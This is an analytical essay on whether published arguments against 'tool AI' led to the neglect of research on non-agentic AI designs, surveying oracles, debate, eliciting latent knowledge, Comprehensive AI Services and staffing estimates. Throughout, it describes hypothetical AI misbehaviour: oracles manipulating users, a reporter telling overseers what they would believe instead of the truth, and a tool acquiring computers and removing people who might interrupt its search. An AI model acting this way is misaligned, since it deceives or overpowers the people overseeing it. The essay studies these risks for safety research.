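# Did Safety Arguments Against Tool AI Cause the Neglect of Non-Agentic Design Research?

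## The question and the possible answers

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) as a safer route to very capable AI than the autonomous, goal-pursuing systems that most writers on AI risk then had in mind. Some of those writers replied that a very capable tool would itself be dangerous. Others replied that tools would not last, because systems that act would outcompete them or somebody would turn the tools into such systems. Few researchers then studied how to keep advanced AI in the role of a tool, and companies put their effort into systems that act. Possible causes of this neglect include the essays against tool AI, commercial demand, and the difficulty of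 the designs.

### Four terms and one drive home

A drive home illustrates the difference between a tool, an oracle and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. In the passage that a user of the discussion forum LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. An oracle only answers questions. The driver asks for the quickest way home, and the system replies but does nothing else. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as a self-driving car does when it steers, brakes and picks another street because of roadworks. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* put the contrast as two requests, "Take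 me to my house" for the agent and "What's the quickest route to get to my house?" for the tool.

A non-agentic design is a system built to remain a tool, an oracle or a predictor even when it becomes very capable. One example would be a route planner that could redesign a whole country's road network but still only drew lines on a map for officials to consider. The Google Maps of 2012 does not qualify because it could do little else, so keeping it a tool required no research.

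For Karnofsky the tool and the agent share their first step. Given a data set D, the program calculates which action A would do most to raise some parameter P:

A* = the action A with the highest predicted P, given D

The tool then displays A*, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent executes A*. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can leave out the execution, since they can separate it from the calculation in nearly all existing software. A year earlier, he had written the same idea as a few lines of mock code in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, the program loops through the possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best one, and ends with an instruction to report it. Changing "report" to "execute" in that last line turns the tool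 into an agent. This one-word difference makes the distinction clear, but it also led many readers to think it fragile.

The word "oracle" also caused some confusion. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of his imagined super-planner as a form of oracle. In 2012 he insisted that his tool was not an oracle, because the oracles in the literature were agents locked in a box, with their own goals and perhaps a reason to get out. Both remarks make sense if "oracle" describes only what a system does (it answers questions) and leaves open how it works inside.

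### Why people dispute the line

One objection is that displaying an answer is already an action. A commenter in the same LessWrong thread imagined asking a superintelligent tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will soon die in pain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, so the reply comes true at no cost. Another commenter answered that a true tool would separate finding an answer from choosing how to present it, so somebody would have to program the manipulation in. Google Maps has a milder version of the problem. Gwern (2016) pointed out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the many drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, sometimes to the point where each driver's best route makes the whole area slower.

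Agency also comes in degrees. A robotaxi steers itself but goes only where the passenger asks. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems on the market, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and settled for a loose list of properties, including reaching a goal without precise instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, and behaving as if in pursuit of an objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", is stricter and counts an entity as agentic only if it has affordances (a range of actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. A designer could therefore keep the intelligence and reduce the other two. On this definition, a language model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goals, and usually acquires them when its developers train it further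 to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people.

Any measure of neglect depends on how "non-agentic" is defined. A good deal of AI looks non-agentic if the term covers every system that doesn't act in the world, but very little does if it covers only systems designed to stay free of goals as they grow more capable.

Products can also change from tools into agents. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that hooking one's car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". By September 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Two months later Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, began to act as well. It can now phone a garage or go online to book a car repair for users in the United States,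 according to Steele (2026), in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*.

### The dispute in brief

Karnofsky and Tallinn debated the question by email in May and June 2011. Karnofsky published a criticism of the Singularity Institute, then the main research group on AI risk, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. By September he had added a note that Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute had replied. Karnofsky later revised his view. Gwern's essay followed in 2016. Chatbots, which mostly answered questions, reached a mass public from late 2022. Agent products followed from 2024, and companies soon began using agents in their slogans. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". Both examples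 come from *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### What it would mean for the essays to have caused the neglect

A causal claim of this sort compares our world with one that nobody can observe. Let R be the amount of research on non-agentic designs, whether one counts it in researcher-years, money or papers. The effect of the essays is then

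E = R(world without the essays) − R(our world)

Suppose ten people work on such designs today. If thirty would have done so without the essays, E is 20, and the essays reduced the field by two thirds. If eleven would have, E is 1, and the essays had little effect, however many readers agreed with them. E could even be negative, because readers of a long explanation of why a design fails also learn that the design exists, and a few may try to fix it.

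The instability argument would very likely have circulated without the essays, though in rougher form. In May 2011, a year before the public dispute, Tallinn was already writing of the "inherent instability" of an oracle, because somebody need only connect it to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next step and then carries it out. Commenters under the 2012 repost made similar points in a line or two each. One listed automatic cars, trading algorithms and autopilots and concluded that "tools won't remain mere tools for long". The essays added a polished version that people could link to, and E measures only the difference that version made.

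The harder complication is overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the result. Suppose a traveler misses a flight because the car battery was dead and a flood had closed the only road to the airport. Fixing either problem alone would have changed nothing, so the effect of each cause, worked out by subtraction, is zero, even though each was sufficient. In the same way, if commercial pressure alone would have kept non-agentic research scarce, E is zero even if the essays convinced everyone who read them. A researcher who says "I dropped the idea after reading Gwern" has shown that an essay influenced someone, but not whether the same person would have dropped the idea a year later on seeing what the companies were building.

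People in this community have had a similar argument about whether the AI safety movement deserves credit for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter asked whether the movement had really "moved the dial" on this research, given that companies had a market incentive to do it themselves. Anyone who gives the movement credit for interpretability should at least allow that it could have held back another line of work.

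### Two groups that neglected the work

The safety community is the researchers, writers and funders who worked on catastrophic AI risk, linked largely through LessWrong, effective altruism (a movement that tries to send money and careers where they do the most good) and a few institutes. It grew to hundreds of people, funded mainly by philanthropy. It was smaller in 2011, when Tallinn knew of two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted. Among so few people, a handful of essays that nearly everyone had read could plausibly have redirected a good share of the work.

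The AI industry is far larger than the safety community, gets its money from customers and investors, and employs many engineers who have probably never read LessWrong. An explanation that works for the safety community may therefore fail for industry, so it helps to define a separate effect, E, for each. The essays could have had a large effect on the safety community and a negligible one on the companies.

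Companies and safety researchers can still influence each other. A safety researcher with no product to sell may study agents because companies are about to release them, and because safety results about systems that nobody builds don't protect anyone. A working non-agentic prototype from a safety group might also have given some company a reason to try one.

### Five explanations and what each would lead one to expect

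If the essays deterred people, interest in non-agentic designs should have fallen after 2012 or 2016, researchers and funders who considered the designs should name the essays among their reasons for not pursuing them, and people who had not read the essays should have kept working on the designs. The LessWrong post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* reports something like this deterrence. It complains that the argument tends to come up as an objection to a line of alignment research, and mentions that Eric Drexler, who has proposed organizing advanced AI as a set of services, felt compelled to add a disclaimer about agents to one of his posts. This is one observer's impression, and Drexler still published his post.

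The agent framing could have caused the neglect without any argument against tools. Much writing on AI risk simply assumed that advanced AI would be a goal-directed agent, and essays could not have dissuaded people from an option they had never considered. If this account is right, the neglect should predate the essays, definitions of AI should include goals, and papers should ignore tools rather than argue against them. Karnofsky complained about this assumption in 2012, citing a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro that defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Tallinn's first response to the idea of an oracle that gets very good at predicting without ever improving itself also fits this account. He thanked Karnofsky for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". The framing explains less after 2012, at least among people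 who followed the dispute, because they then knew about the option.

The commercial explanation is that demand, profit and competition would have made non-agentic work scarce whatever the safety community wrote. If so, companies with no connection to the debate should have built agents just as eagerly, and tools should survive mainly where customers or regulators prefer them. Researchers funded by philanthropy are less exposed to the market, so they should have done relatively more non-agentic work than industry did. If they did not, commerce explains at most part of their neglect of it. *If Anyone Builds It* says companies chose agents because it made business sense, since users want them and investors are excited about them. That is a claim about motives, made by people on one side of the debate over tool AI.

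The effect of commercial incentives is also hard to separate from the effect of the essays, because the instability argument is largely a forecast about commerce. A researcher who gives up on tools because "agents will win in the market" may have got that idea from Gwern or from the business news. Comparing dates helps separate the two influences, as does looking at researchers who never read the essays.

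Perhaps non-agentic designs were neglected because they were too hard to specify. Tallinn asked what would stop an oracle given a very hard mathematical question from causing damage while working out the answer, and Gwern wrote that oracles remained mostly hypothetical because nobody knew how to write down suitable goals for them. If difficulty was the cause, the record should contain attempts, such as disappointing prototypes, papers reporting where the approach failed, and funded projects that stalled. Hardly any attempts would suggest another cause, though not conclusively, since a convincing essay about how hard something is can keep people from trying.

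The remaining explanation is the habits of machine learning as a field, above all its use of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. This training usually produces an agent, meaning a system that acts toward a goal. If researchers already favored this method, agents should have been prominent before 2012, and as prominent in university laboratories with no products to sell as in companies. Non-agentic systems should also have become more common whenever another training method worked better.

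Some evidence supports the early date. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, from 1995, had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* says more bluntly that people will build agents anyway "because ML researchers love making things". The textbook's cover shows that the agent was a respectable organizing idea in 1995, but not that most programmers were building agents. As late as 2012, Karnofsky wrote that practically all software ran as a tool.

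## How much research on non-agentic designs there was

Between 2012, the year of the dispute, and 2023, people in or close to the safety community published at least seven substantial proposals for getting useful answers from a very capable AI without relying on it to act in the world. Whether this amounts to neglect depends on how many people followed up on the proposals and on which of the proposals count as non-agentic, since several would work just as well for supervising an agent.

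### The proposals from 2012 to 2023

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, did the early work on oracles. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, which reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, such as physically isolating it or shaping its goals. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky's post appeared the same year, but they had almost certainly begun the paper before then, so the dispute probably had little influence on it. In 2014 Bostrom discussed oracles and tools in part of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*.

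In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke took up the problem that a forecast can change the thing it forecasts, as the directions on Google Maps change the traffic. An oracle that earns rewards for accuracy might learn to choose forecasts that make themselves come true. Their "counterfactual oracle" takes away the reward for doing so. A random device erases a small share of the answers before anyone reads them, and the oracle earns a score only on those:

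reward = accuracy of the answer, if the device erased it unread; otherwise 0

Suppose the oracle forecasts next month's wheat price and the device erases one answer in a hundred before anyone reads it. The oracle gets no reward for the forecasts traders read. It is scored only on the erased ones, so it can score well only by predicting the price that comes about when nobody has seen the forecast. Manipulating traders therefore doesn't improve its score. The drawback is that every forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. A traffic oracle of this kind would correctly report that a side street would have been empty, and drivers who read the forecast would then crowd the street.

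Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed *AI safety via debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the technique assumes that true claims are in the end easier to argue for than false ones. Debate is a doubtful example of non-agentic design. The debaters only produce text, which makes the pair a kind of oracle, but they are trained to win, and the technique's supporters now mostly hope to use it to oversee strong agents.

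Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, proposed microscope AI, and Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 online post. Researchers would train a network to predict some body of data, but instead of using its predictions to make decisions, they would work out what it had learned and apply that knowledge themselves. A biologist, for example, might discover a regularity in how cells behave by studying the network. The plan depends on far better tools for interpreting networks than anyone had in 2019.

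In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, so the person at the screen sees nothing wrong, although the AI's internal predictions include the theft. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using what the AI knows. But training could instead produce a reporter that gives the answer a person at the screen would believe. The two kinds agree in every case that people can check, so the training data cannot favor the honest one. A solution would make oracles much more trustworthy and would be equally useful for supervising agents.

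Hubinger and four colleagues published *Conditioning Predictive Models* in 2023, when language models, which predict how a text continues, were already very capable. A user could give such a model the opening of a useful document, such as a paper from a future year that solves a problem in AI safety, and let it predict the rest. One danger Hubinger and his colleagues discuss is that the model may predict that AI systems will write most papers by then, and so produce what a malicious AI would have written.

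### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler went furthest in describing a future that does not depend on agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes very capable AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task, and calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. Translation is one of his examples. A superintelligent translation service might handle hundreds of languages and puns that no human could translate, and might need wide knowledge of the world to do so. Alexander explained in *Book Review* (2019), a post about the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, that such a service would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

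Drexler describes an intelligence explosion that happens through AI research and development, rather than through one agent rewriting its own code, as in the usual story. Engineers already build AI through a series of tasks, such as designing and testing a system, and an AI service could take over each task. Better services would speed up the research that produces better services, while people continued to choose what to build. In this picture, agents are one class of product among others, and progress doesn't depend on them.

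Drexler also has a reply to the worry that giving advice is already a way of acting on people. An adviser optimized purely for results would search over messages:

m* = the message m with the best predicted outcome, given that the client hears m

If frightening the client works, m* will be frightening. Drexler would have the system make a different calculation for each action a that the client could take:

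V(a) = the predicted outcome, given that the client does a

The system then shows the options with their costs, benefits and risks. Because V(a) takes the client's action as given, the system can't raise it by choosing different words, so the calculation gives the system no reason to try to sway the client. But Drexler concedes that competition may still favor services with "perversely appealing messages".

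Drexler was less worried about competition in general. He argues that a general-purpose agent would offer customers nothing compelling, because services could do the same things with more room for oversight, and that companies would have little incentive to hand strategic decisions to a machine. He still lists many risks, including that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent or strengthen bad actors. He also calls for further study of the conditions under which a collection of services stays free of agent-like behavior.

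Alexander found most of this convincing but doubted it settled the matter. Planning a defense against nuclear attack, for instance, offers few past examples to learn from and may require something like common sense. Agents might also be easier to train than services. And an AI that directed its own attention, as people do when they choose what to look at and which books to read, might outperform one that didn't. Early readers of his post argued for agents, and many brought up Gwern's essay.

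Comprehensive AI Services is awkward as a research program because Drexler offers it partly as a description of where AI development is already heading. If he is right, nobody has to do anything special to get there, and a reader he persuaded might sensibly work on something else. The forecast has also held up only in part. Alexander remarked in 2019 that Google Translate and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, were two different AIs, and that nobody had reason to combine such skills. Large language models soon combined translation, programming and much else in a single system.

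### What the paper counts can and cannot find

Most statistical surveys of safety research have no category for papers on oracles. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including AI ethics, fairness, explainability, value alignment and reward hacking. None of the eleven concerns oracles or tools, and some fit agents best, such as "interruptibility", which is about whether people can safely stop a system while it is doing something. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses three categories in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) and warns that they are not exhaustive. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, groups the terms in their titles and abstracts into four clusters, one about the safe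 control of agents.

A low count in such a survey may therefore result from the choice of headings. Juric and colleagues also note that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appears only on preprint servers or blogs, never in peer-reviewed outlets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, had decided not to publish most of its research. Microscope AI and eliciting latent knowledge were both released as online write-ups, so a database search would probably have missed them even under a suitable heading. The headings weakly support the idea that an agent framing shaped the field, since the people in Zagreb and Washington who chose them were not regular participants in the LessWrong dispute.

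One survey seems to contradict the premise of neglect. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment writing and used an algorithm to sort it into five clusters. The "tool alignment" cluster holds 593 of the 3,201 articles, or nearly a fifth, and "agent alignment" holds 567. (These shares are approximate, because the clusters add up to more than the 2,845 articles in the two collections they name.) But Kirchner and colleagues count language models as tools. An article on stopping a chatbot from inventing facts could fall into the same cluster as one on keeping a superintelligence free of goals, and only the second is about non-agentic design in the sense meant here.

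### People and money

Staff estimates are a better measure of how much research there was. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, reviews the field every year and divides it into about 70 agendas, meaning groups of people and papers with similar methods or aims. In its 2025 review, which covers the year to November 2025, Arb estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time staff work on Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. No other agenda in the review has a non-agentic system as its stated goal.

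Some neighboring agendas are larger. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 40 people work on extracting latent knowledge and 10 to 100 on Guaranteed-Safe AI, in which a system delivers code or plans together with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification. It estimates 1 to 10 for heuristic explanations, an attempt to explain a network's behavior mathematically in order to predict its rare failures. It gives no estimate for debate. Together with Scientist AI, the agendas with estimates have between 32 and 160 people, if nobody is counted twice. By comparison, more than 500 people work on what the review calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model by optimizing its output, and 100 to 200 work on reverse-engineering networks.

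These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they warn in their *Methodology* that the same people and work can appear under several agendas. Still, only an enormous error could close the gap between at most ten people and more than five hundred.

Funding is harder to trace. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, gives figures for many agendas, from about $20 million for testing the capabilities of models down to $86,000 for a project with one researcher. But the figure is often a whole organization's budget. For example, the review lists the $5.3 million of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, under both its work on containing untrustworthy models and its work on detecting tampered measurements, so adding up the figures would count that money twice. The 2025 edition does not collate funding figures.

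It lists Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a funder of both Scientist AI and Guaranteed-Safe AI, and, under its old name, of extracting latent knowledge. It also lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has made grants for AI safety since 2015, for Scientist AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many smaller grants, for research on AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems. Major safety funders were therefore willing to support such designs by 2025, but the list doesn't show how willing, since each grant could have been small or large. For scale, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million per area if split evenly.

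### One review under three definitions

The same 2025 review shows how much the answer depends on the definition of a non-agentic design. The condensed version of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the number of papers and posts under each agenda. These numbers add up to 772, excluding the separate lists for the big companies and counting some items more than once.

| Definition | Agendas it takes in | Papers and posts | Share of 772 |
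|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Scientist AI | 2 | 0.3% |
| Middle | The above, plus Guaranteed-Safe AI, debate, extracting latent knowledge and heuristic explanations | 27 | 3.5% |
| Wide | The above, plus all other interpretability | 220 | 28% |

Even the narrow figure is on the high side, because one of its two papers, judging by its title, is about the pitfalls of software that automates scientific research, which has little to do with Bengio's proposal. The wide figure includes interpretability work on the argument that microscope AI would need good interpretability tools, so anyone who builds them contributes to it. People could therefore cite this list to support either the claim that hardly anyone worked on non-agentic designs or the claim that a quarter of the field did.

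The wide definition is too broad, because most interpretability researchers study ordinary language models, and their results would help to inspect an agent as much as a tool. The middle definition is easier to defend, though Guaranteed-Safe AI includes plans for a gatekeeper that checks the actions of other AI systems, which presupposes that those systems act. Under any definition close to the strict sense of "non-agentic design", the share is a few percent at most. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research agenda is listed in the review, reported that the three titles in its entry were invented although the links were correct, but three wrong titles out of 772 could not raise the share far above 3.5%.

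### Before and after the essays

The number of proposals rose after the essays of 2012 and 2016, whereas one might expect a decline if the essays had driven people away. One substantial paper on oracles and part of a book chapter appeared from 2012 to 2016, and the other six proposals described above followed from 2017 to 2023. Armstrong had written about oracles before the dispute and was still writing about them five years later. Drexler produced his report at the same Oxford institute, and both almost certainly knew the arguments against tool AI.

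The rest of the field was growing too. Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in safety research from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the growth in peer-reviewed papers from 2016. In the collection used for *Researching Alignment Research*, yearly output rose from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. With the field growing that much, non-agentic designs might have gained a handful of extra proposals while their share of the research either rose or fell.

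The same data can suggest that the essays encouraged research on non-agentic designs or that they suppressed it, depending on how much one assumes there would have been without them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 of 20 articles dealt with such designs in an early year and 10 of 400 in a later one. If the count would have stayed at 2 without the essays, they appear to have added 8 articles. If the topic would instead have kept its early share of 10%, there would have been 40 articles, and the essays appear to have prevented 30 of them.

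Neither assumption is very plausible. Many of the newcomers after 2017 came to study language models and would never have worked on oracles, even without Gwern's argument. Before 2012, the field was so small that a single paper from Oxford would change the percentages, so there was hardly a stable share to preserve. The field was also too small in the early 2010s to compare oracles with a similar topic that nobody had argued against, because each topic had only a few authors, often the same ones.

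The categories also shift from year to year. The 2023 review's lead author wrote that in the five years since he had entered the field "the live agendas have changed completely". The annual reviews listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become about 290 by 2025, so most of the increase must come from the reviewers looking harder. A count of non-agentic work across the three editions would mainly reflect how thoroughly they searched.

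The timing of Gwern's essay also makes its effect hard to isolate. It appeared in 2016, just as deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, was spreading into products. *AI Safety for Everyone* attributes part of the field's growth to that spread. A researcher who moved from oracles to the flaws of real neural networks in 2017 may have been influenced by the essay, or may have moved because there were now systems to experiment on. The dates do rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the essays stopped research on non-agentic designs, but there might still have been two or three times as much of it without them.

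### Prediction research outside the safety community

Mainstream machine learning research routinely studied non-agentic systems. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, Belfiore and Salatino (2022) collected 257,000 AI papers from 1990 to early 2022, about 80 times the number of alignment articles in all of Kirchner's clusters. Those papers cover every kind of AI, including agents, but much of the field consists of programs that label or predict things without acting on the result. For example, a classifier might decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a forecaster might estimate tomorrow's demand for electricity. Even among the safety-related papers that Juric and colleagues gathered, "classification" appears as a keyword 2,089 times and "forecasting" 1,289 times.

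Reinforcement learning is missing from their list of the eleven most common tools and techniques. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers' habits made agents inevitable, at least up to 2019. It is weak because searches for explainability and fairness turn up many papers about classifiers, and because the laboratories that trained the most capable systems may have had different habits from the average author.

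So there was plenty of research on prediction. But developers need no research to keep an electricity forecaster a tool, just as they needed none for Google Maps in 2012. Keeping a predictor a tool becomes difficult when it is capable enough to model the people who read its predictions, or when its developers train it further to please those people. Armstrong and O'Rorke tried to solve this problem with their erasure device before any such predictor existed. By 2023, when Hubinger and colleagues wrote about language models, such a predictor did exist, and companies were already training their language models to follow instructions.

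## What the essays argued and whether it told against research

The best-known critics of tool AI rarely told anyone to stop working on it, and some recommended more work on oracles. The argument that a tool could itself be dangerous gives researchers a problem to fix. The forecast that nobody will use tools might persuade researchers that the work isn't worth doing.

### Karnofsky and the first replies

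Karnofsky wanted more research on tools because he thought they could make later agents safer. In the passage in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested that people could inspect a tool's reasoning and use the tool to test a goal before giving that goal to a system that acts. A good enough tool might make the Institute's theory of "Friendliness" (how to give an AI goals that are good for people) unnecessary.

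He had already heard the argument that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, since that would slow the project down. He therefore saw the race as a reason for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. By the same reasoning, if competition counts against studying tools, it also counts against research on safe agents, since a carefully built agent will probably be slower and more expensive than a careless one.

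One commenter under the repost did use competition in this way, saying they could not see how spending time and money on safer alternatives was relevant, since somebody would build an agent sooner or later. This is a very clear example of reasoning from "agents will win" to "don't work on tools", and it came four years before Gwern's essay.

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle needs goals too, because it has to decide which strategies to try and what information to gather to find a good answer. Karnofsky found this vague. Within six weeks of Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky gave a more detailed answer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) by going through Karnofsky's mock code. The code needs four separate components to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of each action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the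 plan. Yudkowsky pointed out that Karnofsky had not said how any of them would work.

Yudkowsky argued that the planner alone would have to be very capable, using the Rubik's Cube as a comparison. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that planned better than people would have to be able to do this kind of research, including writing its own programs.

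Explaining a tool's recommendations is also hard. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no doctor could check the reasoning. Programmers could give the tool a higher score for plans that people understand, but that would also reward it for influencing people. Yudkowsky cited the example of a patient who despairs at a gloomy forecast. Scoring the tool on good outcomes instead could reward it for telling lies that lead to those outcomes.

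Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact proposal, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate the policy that such an agent would follow, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's formula scores only the system's own sensory input, and that nobody knew how to make it score anything in the outside world. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, nobody could specify a system whose goal was to make gliders, the small shapes that travel across the grid in the Game of Life simulation. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but it applies equally to agents, so it gives no reason to prefer them to tools.

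Yudkowsky said he would want mostly the same team to build a safe planning oracle as to build a safe agent, because both systems need a model of the world and a way to find out what the user wants. He compared the supposed difference to that between optimizing sales for an orange company and for a banana company. He would look less hard for people with experience in the mathematics of self-reference if the oracle was never going to modify itself.

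He also allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best solution. He denied only that this solution was so obvious that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not settled on it, and Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning it. His reply therefore allowed for work on tools but gave the Institute little reason to start a separate program, since much of the work would be the same.

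Yudkowsky touched on economics only briefly, when he disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software makes suggestions to people. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a factory robot moves without a worker approving each movement. He wrote that human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. Gwern later developed this point at length.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had already written about oracles, also thought tools were dangerous, but he treated the dangers as a research topic. In *Tools versus agents*, his reply to Karnofsky, he described tools as only slightly safer than agents, and said oracles were the more sensible approach to look into. A year later, Armstrong (2013) warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* that an oracle could manipulate its users or make them dependent on it. He still judged oracles "strictly safer" than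 general AIs, partly because people could add many layers of precautions.

### How a tool might turn into an agent

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy expected owners to release their oracles. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013; journal version 2014), their survey of dozens of proposals for dealing with very capable AI, takes its main examples from finance and war. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. The operators of some missile-defense systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Where the stakes are high and an opponent is also getting faster, an owner who keeps a person in charge of each decision may lose. An owner who is dying, or losing a war, might free even a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue.

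They also argued that an oracle can gain control without any change to its software. Their example is APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, they may follow its recommendations automatically, and those who disagree may struggle to justify it. Officials also have a reason to follow a machine, because they are hard to blame if its advice turns out badly. Soldiers who shoot wherever a sniper-detecting robot points are in a sense already carrying out its orders.

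Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted nearly all of the instability argument but still recommended research on oracles. They called oracles a useful stepping stone toward safe agents, and in their survey's conclusion they listed oracle AI among the proposals with promise in the medium term. They thought oracles could not solve the whole problem, because a cautious team with an oracle cannot prevent somebody else from building an agent.

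Bostrom was more critical of tools in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), he divided very capable AIs into "castes": oracles, tools, genies (which carry out a command and wait for the next), and sovereigns (which pursue long-range aims on their own). Each caste could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle could explain how to build a sovereign, for example. The castes therefore differ in how people might control them but hardly at all in what they could eventually do. Bostrom also thought oracles were less clearly the safest caste than they seem, since an oracle could give enormous power to whoever asks the questions.

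Bostrom objected that a tool could do harm while searching for an answer. Suppose a programmer writes a test that a solution must pass and leaves the software to find one. If the search is sophisticated, the software will first plan how to search, including what data to collect and how much computing power to use. In extracts from the book that Gwern reproduces, Bostrom describes a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt. If the software carries out the plan, the catastrophe happens before anyone has seen an answer. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent might need search this powerful. In that case, he wrote, it would be better to build an agent, because the programmers could more easily see what determines its output.

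This may be the most discouraging passage in the dispute for anyone thinking of working on tools, because it gives a safety reason to prefer agents. That reason holds only if no one can build a powerful search that stays within its limits, and whether anyone can is itself a research question. Bostrom also viewed oracles more favorably, and thought that even one whose goals differed from its user's might be useful. Grace suggested several related questions for her readers to research, including whether an oracle without goals is feasible and which castes would win if people developed them side by side.

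Armstrong (2014), *Tools want to become agents*, gives a different argument for why a tool might become an agent. The tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, which include money, energy and the tool itself. Because the tool may be more capable than everything else the owner has, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. For example, if a charity asked how to distribute mosquito nets, the tool might recommend that the charity hand over its bank account and let the tool place the orders. The smarter the tool, the better such a plan becomes. A plan could also have this effect without making it explicit, for example by requiring staff to consult the tool at every step.

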